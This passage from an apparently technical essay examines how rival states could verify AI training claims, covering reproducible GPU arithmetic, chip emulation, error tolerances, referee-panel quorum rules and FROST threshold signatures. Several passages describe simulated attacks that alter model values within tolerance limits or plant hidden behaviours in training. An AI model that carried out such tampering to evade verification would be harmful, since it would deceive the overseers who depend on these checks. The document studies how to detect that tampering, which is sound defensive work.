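### Fixing the order of operations

One remedy is to make every machine round in the same way. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, did this by computing in 64 bits and rounding the results to 32, which usually removed small differences between chips. When a value was so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it in opposite directions, the trainer recorded the direction and the auditor followed the record. Training slowed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. The records took up 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so a run of 10,000 steps would produce 180 gigabytes. Arun and colleagues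 object that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra digits.

RepOps, the library that accompanies Verde, fixes the order of the additions. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum. RepOps lets the chip compute the entries in parallel and in any order, but it adds the products within each entry one after another, from first to last. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, since IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, doesn't specify their last digits.

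Adding in sequence leaves part of the chip idle. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer models took with RepOps than with the usual Nvidia routines:

| Model | Nvidia chip | Extra time, running the model | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
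| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The penalty tends to fall as the work gets larger, because big matrices keep the chip busy even without parallel sums. For matrix multiplication alone, it was about 200 per cent for matrices 256 entries wide, and for large ones it settled at about 35 per cent on a T4 and 60 to 70 per cent on an RTX 3090. The eight-billion-parameter model didn't fit in the available memory for full training, so its figure is for a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

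A referee would barely notice this slowdown, since it runs only a single operator. For the claimant, it slows the whole training run, because nobody can make an ordinary run reproducible afterwards. If training took 67 per cent longer, three months would become five. A treaty that relied on this method would have to require it before training began.

RepOps also had serious limits when it came out in 2025. It worked only in 32-bit precision, while developers commonly train in 16 bits or fewer. It covered only runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), and splitting a run across many GPUs adds more sums that must also be done in a fixed order. Arun and colleagues benchmarked it only on Nvidia hardware, although they released a small demonstration in which a GPU and an ordinary processor produced matching results.

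Later work has removed most of these limits. OPEN-1B's auditing software gets matching results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips, and x86 and ARM CPUs. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a method for training in MXFP4, a format that stores most numbers in only four bits. The method fixes the blocks in which numbers share a scale factor and merges partial sums exactly, so dividing the work differently doesn't change the total. The training state is bit-for-bit identical on AMD and Nvidia GPUs and under different ways of dividing the work among them. Training is often still faster than in a common 16-bit format. Four-bit arithmetic is faster anyway, so this comparison doesn't show how much reproducibility slows training, but it does suggest that developers can have reproducibility at modern training speeds.

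### Emulating the claimant's chip

Fixing the order requires the claimant to train with special software. With emulation, the claimant can use its normal routines, and the referee runs a program that rounds every result as the claimant's chip would.

Chip makers don't publish all the necessary details, so Badash and colleagues worked them out by experiment. To find out which products a chip adds first, they gave one group of products large values that cancel out and gave the rest tiny values. They repeated the sum with the group set to zero. If the two results matched, the large values must have cancelled before the tiny ones were added, because otherwise the tiny ones would have been lost to rounding. Similar tests showed how many bits the chip keeps and that it cuts off surplus bits instead of rounding to the nearest value. The resulting simulators run on an ordinary processor and matched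 the chips on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. They cover three generations of Nvidia hardware but only matrix multiplication. Badash and colleagues left building them into a complete model for later.

Cankaya did this for a language model with four billion parameters. Besides matrix multiplication, the emulator had to reproduce Nvidia's shortcuts for exponentials and square roots. Cankaya exhaustively recorded the chip's outputs for these. The emulator also had to use the same routine as Nvidia's closed-source library for matrices of each shape. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in the library's choices, so catalogued them. In one test of the model's attention layer, on a text of 4,000 tokens (word fragments), the emulator reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

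The referee can only do this if it knows what to imitate. Cankaya lists five things that the developer must record:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how the work was divided among chips
- the versions of all software, including any custom routines
- the batch size at each pass through the network

The claimant should commit to this record before anyone challenges the result. Otherwise it could try different descriptions of its set-up afterwards and pick the one that best excuses its output.

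The rounding errors then become useful evidence. If a state secretly changes its software or adds undeclared work to a batch, the last digits of the output may change. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could oblige developers to use routines that reveal such changes. A reproducible library removes some of these traces by design. *CertiSum*, for example, gives the same result however the work is divided among the GPUs, so the result can't be used to tell how a state divided the work.

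Emulation is still incomplete for a panel that judges training. Cankaya tested only inference, the running of a finished model. Training also has to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and some routines for this let parallel units add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so even the same chip can give different results from one run to the next. Deterministic routines exist, and Cankaya reports that frontier developers already prefer them. The experiments also covered only Nvidia chips, but Cankaya expects the method to carry over to AMD's because other researchers have measured their arithmetic in a similar way.

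Emulation is also much more practical for the referee than for the challenger. An ordinary processor can emulate one operator in reasonable time, but the challenger has to repeat a long stretch of training before there is a dispute to referee. In practice, the challenger would need the same model of chip as the claimant, and a state can't count on its rival's suppliers to sell it any.

### Accepting a close match

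A third remedy is to let the machines differ and ask only whether their results are close enough. *DTX* (2026), which describes a chip for training AI models, gives a good argument for this. The chip adds numbers in a tree, first in pairs and then in pairs of sums. Let u be the largest relative error from one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. When a chip adds K numbers x₁, x₂, …, the error can be as large as:

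- (K − 1) · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + …) if it adds them in sequence
- ⌈log₂ K⌉ · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + …) if it adds them in a balanced tree

For a sum of 4,096 numbers, the factor in front of u is 4,095 if they are added in sequence and 12 if they are added in a tree. Forcing such a chip to imitate a sequential sum would make it slower and, in the worst case, less accurate. *DTX* therefore recommends comparing the chip's results with a more precise reference calculation and deriving the permitted error from formulas like these.

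*TAO* applies the idea to disputes, with two kinds of limit for each operator. The first is a calculated bound on the rounding error. For the second, the model's owner runs 50 inputs on four kinds of Nvidia GPU, records how far the results differ, and multiplies the differences by three. For a language model with eight billion parameters, most of the measured differences were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while the calculated bounds were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². A party loses if its output exceeds the calculated bound. If the output is within that bound, a committee can apply the stricter measured limit. Each member reruns the operator on its own machine and the majority decides, which is very close to a panel voting on a one-step check.

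The gap between the two limits affects whether cheating can succeed. *TAO* reports simulated attacks that altered values inside a model to change its prediction while staying within the limits. Up to 2.4 per cent of attacks on the eight-billion-parameter model succeeded under the version of the calculated bound that the protocol uses. None succeeded under the measured limits, which also produced no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs.

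Numerical precision matters as well. In tests of AFTUNE, Jin and colleagues found that a common 16-bit format left honest errors in inference large enough to hide an attack. Using 32 bits made the errors a thousand to ten thousand times smaller, which was too small to hide one. Training was safer even in 16 bits, because planting a hidden behaviour required changing the weights by far more than the normal replay error.

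These results are encouraging, but they don't show what a cheat could achieve over a long run. If honest rounding errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and after 10,000 steps they add up to about 100 times the error of one step. Deliberate nudges of the same size in a single direction would add up to 10,000 times that error. This is a rough calculation that ignores how training amplifies or dampens small changes. *TAO* only sketches how its protocol would extend to training. Badash and colleagues object more generally that tolerances based on typical errors lack formal guarantees against someone trying to exploit them.

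Someone also has to decide whose errors count as normal. Karvonen and colleagues check a language model's output by replaying it with the same random seed and comparing any deviations with the range found in honest set-ups. More than 98 per cent of tokens match. For one model, pooling two kinds of Nvidia chip widened the range so much that the test missed a small change to the sampling settings. The test caught that change when both sides used the same set-up. One popular software package deviated so much that they left it out of the pool. They conclude that users must decide which differences to accept.

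The states on a panel would have to negotiate that decision. Each would want its own chips to count as honest, and every noisy chip the panel admitted would widen the margin for everyone, so a state that planned to cheat would have a reason to propose one. The question would also come up again with new hardware, since *TAO* acknowledges that new devices can exceed the old limits and cause disputes between honest parties.

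A tolerance also complicates the search for the disputed operator, because comparing hashes can't show whether two results are close. The parties have to compare the actual tensors, and *TAO* needs a common rule for doing so. Without one, two honest parties may disagree about which part of the computation is at fault. At the end of the search, each seat needs the claimant's actual output as well as the inputs, which exposes a little more of the model.

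### What a dissenting vote means

With exact matching, a dissenting vote is a sign that something has gone wrong. The dissenter may have a faulty machine, be running software that departs from the agreed rules, or be lying. The panel can find where the computations diverged by using Verde's method on its own members, breaking the operator into smaller steps until one calculation is left.

When outputs only have to match within a tolerance, honest seats can disagree. Suppose the limit is three millionths, and the claimant's output differs by 2.9 millionths from one seat's result and by 3.1 millionths from another's. The two seats vote in opposite ways even though both have done their job. A claimant that knows which machines the seats use could also aim for a false output that falls just within the limit for a majority of them. Tight limits leave little room for this but make honest disagreement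 more likely.

Exact matching therefore looks like the better basis for a binding vote, provided the states can agree on a specification. The specification would have to fix the number format, the order of every sum, the method for computing exponentials, and whether a multiplication followed by an addition rounds once or twice. A chip that can't follow these rules has to emulate one that can, or the seat has to use different hardware. This limits the choice of hardware less than one might expect, because a single operator can run on an ordinary processor. Diversity would suffer more if every seat installed the same library instead of writing its own from the specification, because the seats would then share its bugs.

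Evidence from different chipmakers' hardware also favours exact matching. *CertiSum* covers AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and the OPEN-1B software adds Apple chips and CPUs. The emulators and *TAO*'s measured limits rest on experiments with only Nvidia chips. AFTUNE replays GPU computations on CPUs, but the results match only within a tolerance.

However, AMD, Nvidia and Apple are all American companies, and none of these tests lists a Chinese AI accelerator. For the one-step check, a domestically made ARM processor would probably be enough for a Chinese referee. A Chinese challenger that had to repeat a long stretch of an American training run would need accelerators that follow the same specification, and nobody seems to have demonstrated that yet.

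## Majority, supermajority and unanimity compared

If every honest seat gets the same hash for operator 2,731, the voting rule only has to handle seats that lie, break down or stay silent. The usual rule is a quorum, which requires matching votes from k of the n seats for a ruling. On a panel of five, k is 3 for a majority, 4 for a supermajority and 5 for unanimity. If no verdict gets k votes, the panel deadlocks.

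### The trade between wrong rulings and deadlock

A cheat who wants a wrong ruling needs k corrupt seats, because the honest ones all vote for the other side. A cheat who only wants to prevent a ruling needs n − k + 1 seats, which leaves the others one vote short. The panel therefore survives k − 1 corrupt seats without a wrong ruling, and n − k silent seats without deadlock. These two numbers always have the same sum:

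(k − 1) + (n − k) = n − 1

Raising the quorum by one lets the panel tolerate one more corrupt seat but one fewer silent seat. Tolerating more of both requires a larger panel.

| Quorum | Corrupt seats needed for a wrong ruling | Seats needed to block a ruling | Corrupt seats survived | Silent seats survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
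| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

A panel can't tolerate its maximum number of corrupt seats and its maximum number of failed seats at the same time, because a seat that votes for the wrong party also withholds its vote from the right one. On a 3-of-5 panel, two corrupt seats can't change or block the ruling by themselves. But if the machine of one of the three honest seats breaks down, the vote is two against two and there is no ruling.

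In *UpRight Cluster Services*, Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues (2009) apply the same arithmetic to computer services that run as several copies. Their software sets one limit on how many copies can give wrong answers (r) and another on how many can fail in any way, including by going silent (u). It needs u + r + 1 copies to carry out requests, so the two limits again add up to one less than the total. They separate the limits because they expect silence to be more common than wrong answers. Silence is probably more common among states too, since a government can excuse a missing vote more easily than a false one.

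In one of their examples, the service runs four copies and tolerates two failures, of which one may be a wrong answer. The equivalent panel would have four members and need only two votes for a verdict, which is less than a majority. This works as long as no more than one member lies. If two do, both verdicts can get two votes, and each party gets a valid ruling in its favour. A panel between states should therefore always require more than half its members to agree.

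### Who holds the seats

The table treats all seats alike, but a litigant will vote for itself whatever the hash is. Suppose the panel consists of the claimant, the challenger and one neutral state. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the litigants' votes cancel out and the neutral state decides alone. Under a 3-of-3 rule, as in Cankaya's auditing room, each litigant has a veto.

A litigant could also use its veto to smuggle out information, since each deliberate device failure can leak one bit. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate before they become suspicious.

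With two litigants and three neutrals under a 3-of-5 rule, the honest party and the cheat each have their own vote and need two neutrals to win. More generally, a k-of-n panel that includes both litigants works like a (k − 1)-of-(n − 2) panel of neutrals. A 4-of-5 panel therefore needs all three of its neutrals to agree, and a 4-of-7 panel works like 3-of-5 among its neutrals. A 5-of-5 panel would need four votes from three neutrals, so it could never rule against an unwilling litigant.

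The neutrals need even more agreement if both litigants are wrong, which could happen if the challenger also made a mistake. The litigants won't vote for a verdict of "neither", so the neutrals have to supply the whole quorum. On a 3-of-5 panel, one silent neutral would then cause deadlock.

A majority rule gives less protection when the litigants have allies on the panel. Suppose a seven-seat panel includes both litigants and two reliable allies of each, leaving one neutral state. The other six split evenly and the neutral state decides, so a cheat has to win over only that state, even though a 4-of-7 rule can in theory withstand three corrupt seats. A panel of three neutral states deciding by majority would be safer, because the cheat would need to win over two of them.

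Litigants' votes therefore seem to add little. When one litigant is right, the outcome is the same as if only neutrals voted, with a slightly lower quorum. When both are wrong, their votes make a ruling harder to reach. A litigant's machine can still screen what leaves the system without having a vote.

Choosing the panel by lot makes it harder to bribe the members in advance. *TAO* draws its committee from a pool of participants after the dispute has begun, and assumes that most of those drawn are honest. This is a stronger assumption than an honest majority in the pool, especially when the pool is small. If 5 of 15 eligible states are corrupt and the treaty body draws 5 at random, there is a 17 per cent chance that at least 3 of those drawn are corrupt. Drawing 7 reduces the chance of a corrupt majority to 10 per cent, and if all 15 voted, the 5 corrupt states could not form a majority.

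### The odds when seats err independently

Negotiators can't know how many seats will be corrupt, but they can work with probabilities. Suppose each seat has a 0.1 chance of voting for the wrong party, whether because of a fault, a bribe or political pressure, and that each seat's chance is independent of the others. A 2-of-3 panel rules wrongly if two seats err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

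For any panel, if p is the chance that a seat errs, the chance of a wrong ruling is the sum of

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j seats out of n. Swapping p and 1 − p gives the chance of a correct ruling, and whatever remains is the chance of no ruling.

| Panel | Wrong ruling | No ruling |
|---|---|---|
| One referee | 10% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0% |
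| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates wrong rulings, but a panel of three then fails to rule in more than a quarter of cases. A panel of seven that requires a supermajority of five makes about a fifth as many wrong rulings as that panel of three and fails to rule about a tenth as often.

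These figures are for panels without litigants. If both litigants have votes and one of them is right, a 3-of-5 panel is wrong as often as its three neutral members would be deciding by majority alone, which is 2.8 per cent of the time instead of 0.86 per cent.

The calculation also overstates the risk from broken machines. A corrupt seat votes for the cheat, but a faulty processor will almost never produce the cheat's hash, and its result will usually match neither party's. If seats vote only "claimant", "challenger" or "neither", two machines with unrelated faults can still produce a ruling of "neither". The panel can prevent this by having each seat submit the hash it computed and counting only identical hashes towards the quorum. Unrelated faults would then cause deadlock instead of a wrong ruling.

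A dishonest seat could submit 32 bytes of the claimant's secret data in place of a hash. The comparison would therefore have to happen inside the guarded room, and only the verdict could leave.

### What Condorcet's theorem assumes

With majority rule, the chance of error in the table falls from 10 per cent to 2.8, 0.86 and 0.27 as the panel grows. This follows from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a modern version, in which a group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, the probability that the majority is right increases with each larger odd group size and approaches certainty.

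States with different equipment and different allies won't be equally reliable, and adding less reliable members can make a panel worse. Under majority rule, three members that each err 5 per cent of the time rule wrongly in 0.73 per cent of cases. If two members that each err 30 per cent of the time join them, the panel of five rules wrongly in 1.6 per cent of cases. But under the same assumptions, two new members improve the panel as long as each errs less than about 19 per cent of the time, which is almost four times the original members' error rate.

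Unequal votes would solve this in principle. When votes are independent and there are two options, a weighted vote is the rule most likely to find the truth. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends this result to more general kinds of input than votes. A voter's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of casting that vote when it is correct and the probability of casting it when it is wrong. A seat that errs 5 per cent of the time gets a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, and one that errs 30 per cent of the time gets ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.8. In the example, the two weak seats would never change the outcome, because any two of the strong seats would outweigh all the other seats combined.

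States would first have to agree on each other's error rates, which seems unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar debate about whether democracies should favour competent voters. Critics object that any measure of competence may be misleading and that the people who lose influence are owed a justification. A government whose vote counted a quarter as much as its rival's would surely raise both objections. Equal votes for members that pass a common technical test are easier to defend.

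The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Secret voting stops seat holders from copying each other, but they can still make the same error if they share evidence, methods or software. Adding seats does little to correct an error that all the holders share.

A voter can also have a high average success rate and still be useless. If 80 per cent of disputed results are honest, a voter that always sides with the claimant is right 80 per cent of the time, well over half, but is wrong every time a claimant cheats. A stricter version of the theorem excludes such a voter by requiring each one to be right more often than wrong both when the claimant is honest and when it is cheating. Treaty negotiators could test for this by giving candidates practice disputes of both kinds with known answers.

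### Repeating a step takes fewer seats than agreeing on the evidence

Computer scientists usually start from the number of corrupt members, f, and ask how many members the group needs in total. For the one-step check, the quorum has to be at least f + 1 so that the corrupt members can't reach it by themselves. The group also needs f + 1 honest members so that it can still reach the quorum if the corrupt ones refuse to vote. The total is 2f + 1, so a group of three can handle one corrupt member and a group of five can handle two.

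This works only if all honest panel members get the same answer. Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić (2016), in *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication*, note that the standard way of running one service on many machines requires the service to be deterministic. ("Byzantine" describes members that may behave in any way, including maliciously.) Exact arithmetic makes a panel's computation deterministic.

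Honest seats may disagree about which messages arrived and in what order, because a message can reach one capital before another. Suppose seats A and B are honest, C is corrupt, and the challenger's reply has reached A but not B. C tells A that it received the reply and tells B that it didn't. A now counts two votes out of three for "arrived", and B counts two out of three for "did not arrive". They can't safely wait to hear from each other, because without a limit on how long a message can take, they can't tell a slow seat from a failed one.

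A fourth seat solves the problem if every decision then requires three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two seats, and at most one of those is corrupt. The other is honest and won't tell the two groups different things, so they can't reach opposite decisions. More generally, if up to f of n seats may be corrupt, a group has to be able to decide after hearing from n − f seats, because the other f may never answer. Two groups of that size share at least n − 2f seats. To guarantee that at least one shared seat is honest, n − 2f must be greater than f, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

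Older systems used the same 3f + 1 machines to agree on the order of requests and to carry them out, tolerating f corrupt machines. Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003) split these jobs between two groups in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*. The first group still has 3f + 1 machines, which agree on the order and certify it. The second group carries out the requests and needs only 2g + 1 machines to tolerate g corrupt ones. The client accepts an answer once g + 1 machines in the second group have given it.

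Yin and colleagues point out that it makes sense to have fewer of the machines that do the work, since they are likely to be more expensive. The same reasoning applies to a divided referee, because only the members that recompute operator 2,731 need the claimant's tensors. A treaty could therefore have four registries and three recomputing seats to tolerate one corrupt member in each group, or seven registries and five recomputing seats to tolerate two. A single dishonest registry could then no longer make a message count as late.

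Even this arrangement can't guarantee a decision by a particular date. Yin and colleagues note that no system can guarantee progress without some assumption about message delivery, and they assume that a message eventually gets through if the sender keeps repeating it. The registries would agree on a single order of events, but if message delays have no limit, nobody can show that a party missed a deadline through its own fault. States might prefer to guarantee a maximum delivery time, by courier if necessary. With that guarantee and signed messages, 2f + 1 registries can be enough.

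The panel doesn't always need all its recomputing seats either. *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution* (Wood, Singh and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that runs only f + 1 copies of a service in normal operation and starts more if something goes wrong. A 3-of-5 panel could similarly begin with three seats drawn by lot. If all three agree, they already form a quorum, and the other two never see the tensors. At the error rate of 0.1 used above, all three would agree in 73 per cent of cases. This reduces exposure without changing the quorum, so a cheat still needs three corrupt seats.

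### Different quorums to condemn and to clear

The referees can wrongly condemn the claimant state by ruling for the challenger, or wrongly clear it by ruling for the claimant. These are different mistakes, so the two verdicts can require different quorums.

On a panel of n seats, let c votes condemn and a votes clear. If c + a is n or less, both verdicts can pass at once. If the sum is n + 1, exactly one verdict passes whenever everyone votes, and if it is greater, some votes end without a ruling. For five seats that each err with probability 0.1, the possibilities include:

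| Votes to condemn | Votes to clear | Honest claimant condemned | Cheating claimant cleared | No ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.046% | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.046% | 0% |

Lowering the quorum needed to clear a claimant from four to two turns cases that would have ended without a ruling into acquittals. An honest claimant is as well protected as before and its case is no longer left open, but 8.1 per cent of cheats are acquitted.

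The rule for missing votes can have a similar effect. In *TAO*, a provider loses unless a majority of the committee accepts its output. If three of five members stay silent, the provider loses even if the other two accept. A treaty could instead clear the claimant unless four of five members voted to condemn it. Silence would then help the claimant, and there would always be an outcome.

Negotiators can derive a quorum from how bad they think each mistake is. If each of five panel members is right nine times out of ten, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its verdict by 9, and two opposing votes cancel out. A vote of 3 to 2 for condemnation therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 9, a vote of 4 to 1 by 9³ = 729, and a unanimous vote by 9⁵ = 59,049. Suppose that condemning an honest state is 100 times as bad as clearing a cheat, so the panel should condemn only if the odds of guilt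 exceed 100 to 1. If guilt and innocence seem equally likely beforehand, four votes are enough. If nine out of ten challenged claimants are honest, the odds after a 4 to 1 vote are 81 to 1, and the panel should require all five votes.

Whether a wrongful condemnation is that much worse is debatable. Cankaya warns that a treaty will collapse if its members treat every technical fault as a violation, but also that it will deter less if cheats can pass off violations as faults. Deterrence depends on the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. With quorums of four and two, the panel still condemns 92 per cent of cheats whose results come before it, compared with 99 per cent under simple majority. This difference matters little if the penalty is severe, and the same quorums reduce an honest claimant's risk of condemnation by a factor of almost 19.

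That argument is weaker against a cheat who picks which seats to corrupt. If two votes are enough to clear, the cheat needs only two seats, or one neutral if the cheat also has a vote, while the challenger would have to persuade all three neutrals. A low quorum to clear therefore makes sense only on a larger panel without litigants. On a panel of seven neutrals, with five votes needed to condemn and three to clear, a cheat would have to corrupt three seats, as many as on a five-seat panel that decides by simple majority. At the same error rate, the seven-seat panel would condemn an honest claimant in 0.018 per cent of cases and clear a cheating one in 2.6 per cent.

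High quorums can also give honest members a reason to vote against their own evidence. Suppose condemning takes four of five votes, and one member's machine indicates that the claimant is honest. That member's vote matters only if exactly three of the other four vote to condemn. Then the evidence, including the member's own, is 3 to 2 for guilt, so a member who considers wrongful condemnation and wrongful acquittal equally bad should vote to condemn. If several members reason this way, the higher quorum loses much of its protective effect.

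Game theorists have studied this problem in juries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they generally find that it isn't rational for everyone to vote sincerely, but that a carefully chosen voting rule can make it rational. In this example, a member who agreed that condemning an honest state was 100 times as bad would have no reason to misreport, because odds of 9 to 1 would not be enough for it to condemn. Voters may also care about being honest. A panel can encourage that by making each member sign both its verdict and the hash it computed. A member who votes against its own result then has to contradict itself on the record or sign a false hash.

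## Threshold signatures as the form of the ruling

When three of five panel members have voted for the same verdict, the recipient outside the panel has to be able to recognise the result as a ruling. The recipient might be an official of the treaty body, or an AI chip that stays locked until a ruling clears its owner. Neither has access to the vote itself, so both depend on what the panel sends them.

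The simplest option is for the members to send their own signatures. Each member makes a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of the private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the public key. The treaty body stores all five public keys and accepts a verdict with valid signatures from any three members.

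The members must all sign the same message, which should include the case number, the hashes of the two disputed records, the verdict and the version of the rules. If they signed only the word "claimant", someone could attach the signatures to another case.

Bitcoin wallets with several owners commonly work this way, according to Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*. The drawback is length. In *ROAST*, Ruffing, Jin and Nick give the example of Liquid, a payment network in which 11 of 15 operators must approve certain transfers. Each of these transfers puts 15 public keys and 11 signatures on the Bitcoin blockchain, which makes the fees high. In a common format, a key takes 32 bytes and a signature 64, so the keys and signatures take about 1.2 kilobytes per transfer. A 3-of-5 panel would need 352 bytes.

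A threshold signature replaces a list of individual signatures with one 64-byte signature that panel members can produce only if at least k of them take part. Anyone checking it needs one public key and doesn't need to know how many seats the panel has or who holds them.

### Splitting a key into shares

Threshold signatures build on Adi Shamir's 1979 method for splitting a secret, which uses the fact that two points determine a line but one point doesn't.

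Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three seats should be able to recover it. All sums are modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each seat one point on the line 7 + 3x:

- seat 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10
- seat 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- seat 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. To find it, seats 1 and 3 multiply their shares by weights that depend only on which seats take part. These are 3/(3 − 1) for seat 1 and 1/(1 − 3) for seat 3. Modulo 11, halving a number is the same as multiplying it by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves 1. The weights are therefore 7 and 5, and

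7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95 = 8 × 11 + 7,

which leaves 7, the secret.

One share reveals nothing about the secret. Seat 1 knows that the line has height 10 at x = 1, but for every secret from 0 to 10, some slope gives a line through that point. For a quorum of three, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, and for a quorum of k, a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real schemes replace 11 with a prime number of about 76 digits.

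If the secret is a signing key, the panel should never reassemble it, because anyone who did could then sign any ruling alone. The dealer who splits the key could do the same.

### Making a key that nobody holds

FROST is a widely studied threshold signature scheme, specified for the Internet Research Task Force in RFC 9591 (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024). In one option it describes, a dealer generates the key and must choose it at random, keep it confidential and delete it after handing out the shares. A dealer who kept a copy could issue any ruling, so the states would have to trust a single party again.

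The original paper by Komlo and Goldberg (2020), *FROST*, avoids this with distributed key generation, in which every seat acts as a dealer. Each seat picks its own random line and sends every other seat one point on it. A seat's final share is the sum of the points it holds, including the one it kept for itself. With three seats and a quorum of two, modulo 11, this could look as follows:

| Dealer | Secret line | Point for seat 1 | Point for seat 2 | Point for seat 3 |
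|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 1 | 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Seat 2 | 6 + 5x | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Seat 3 | 8 + 8x | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Sum | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The shares are the same as before, but nobody has ever computed the key, 7. Seat 1 knows only that it contributed 4.

A dishonest seat might send points that don't lie on one line, which would give the others inconsistent shares. To prevent this, each seat publishes commitments to the two numbers that define its line. The commitments are powers of a fixed number, which in the toy example is 2, calculated modulo 23. These powers repeat after 11 steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-11 arithmetic as the shares. Seat 1 publishes 2⁴ = 16 and 2¹ = 2. Seat 3, which received the point 7, checks that 2⁷ equals 16 × 2³. Both are 13 modulo 23, so the point is on the line.

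Finding the exponent is the discrete logarithm problem. It is easy with numbers this small, but FROST's security depends on it being hard in the large groups used in practice.

The panel's public key is the product of the three commitments to the constant terms, 2⁴ × 2⁶ × 2⁸, which also leaves 13. The last seat to publish could choose a commitment that cancels the others' contributions and leaves a public key whose private key it knows. Komlo and Goldberg therefore make each seat prove that it knows the secret number behind its own commitment. The seats also need to compare the commitments they received, because a dishonest seat could send different ones to different seats.

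If any check fails, the procedure stops. A seat could exploit this by forcing restarts until it liked the resulting key, but Komlo and Goldberg expect people to investigate the cause before trying again. States could do this fairly easily, since they would rarely generate a key and could do so with everyone's technicians in the same room.

### How FROST signs a ruling

FROST produces Schnorr signatures. A single signer with private key s and public key Y = gˢ would pick a random number r that it uses only once (a nonce), compute R = gʳ, and hash R, Y and the message to get a number c, the challenge. The signature is R together with z = r + c × s. Anyone can check it by confirming that gᶻ = R × Yᶜ.

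This formula uses only addition and multiplication by known numbers, so several seats can each compute part of z from their own share of the key and then add the parts. The protocol in RFC 9591 does this in two rounds, with a coordinator passing the messages.

In the first round, each participating seat picks two nonces, d and e, keeps them secret and sends the coordinator the commitments gᵈ and gᵉ. In the second round, the coordinator sends every participant the message and the full list of commitments. Each seat checks that it is willing to sign the message and that its own commitments are on the list. It then computes:

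1. a binding factor b for each participant, by hashing the public key, the message, the list of commitments and that participant's number
2. the value R, by combining everyone's commitments and binding factors
3. the challenge c, as in an ordinary Schnorr signature
4. its part of the signature, d + e × b + w × s × c, where s is its key share and w is its Shamir weight

The coordinator adds the parts and checks the total against the panel's public key.

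Suppose seats 1 and 3 sign with the toy key. Seat 1 has nonces 2 and 1, seat 3 has nonces 1 and 2, their binding factors come out as 2 and 4, and the challenge is 3:

- seat 1 sends 2 + 1 × 2 + 7 × 10 × 3 = 214, which leaves 5 modulo 11
- seat 3 sends 1 + 2 × 4 + 5 × 5 × 3 = 84, which leaves 7

The total is 12, which is 1 modulo 11, so z = 1. The commitments combine to R = 4. The checker computes 2¹ = 2 and 4 × 13³, which is also 2 modulo 23. The two values match, so the signature is valid, and it looks exactly like the signature of a single person whose private key is 7.

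The nonces hide each seat's share, and using the same pair twice can expose it, so a seat has to delete its nonces after signing. In some earlier schemes, a dishonest member could open many signing sessions at once and combine the honest members' answers into a signature on a message they had never approved. FROST's binding factor prevents this by making each answer work only with one message and one list of participants.

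A corrupt coordinator can't forge a ruling or learn the key, but it can refuse to pass on messages or falsely accuse a seat of misbehaving. Rival states would probably prefer to have no coordinator. Connolly and colleagues describe a variant in which each seat sends its messages to all the others, which is easy enough for a panel of five.

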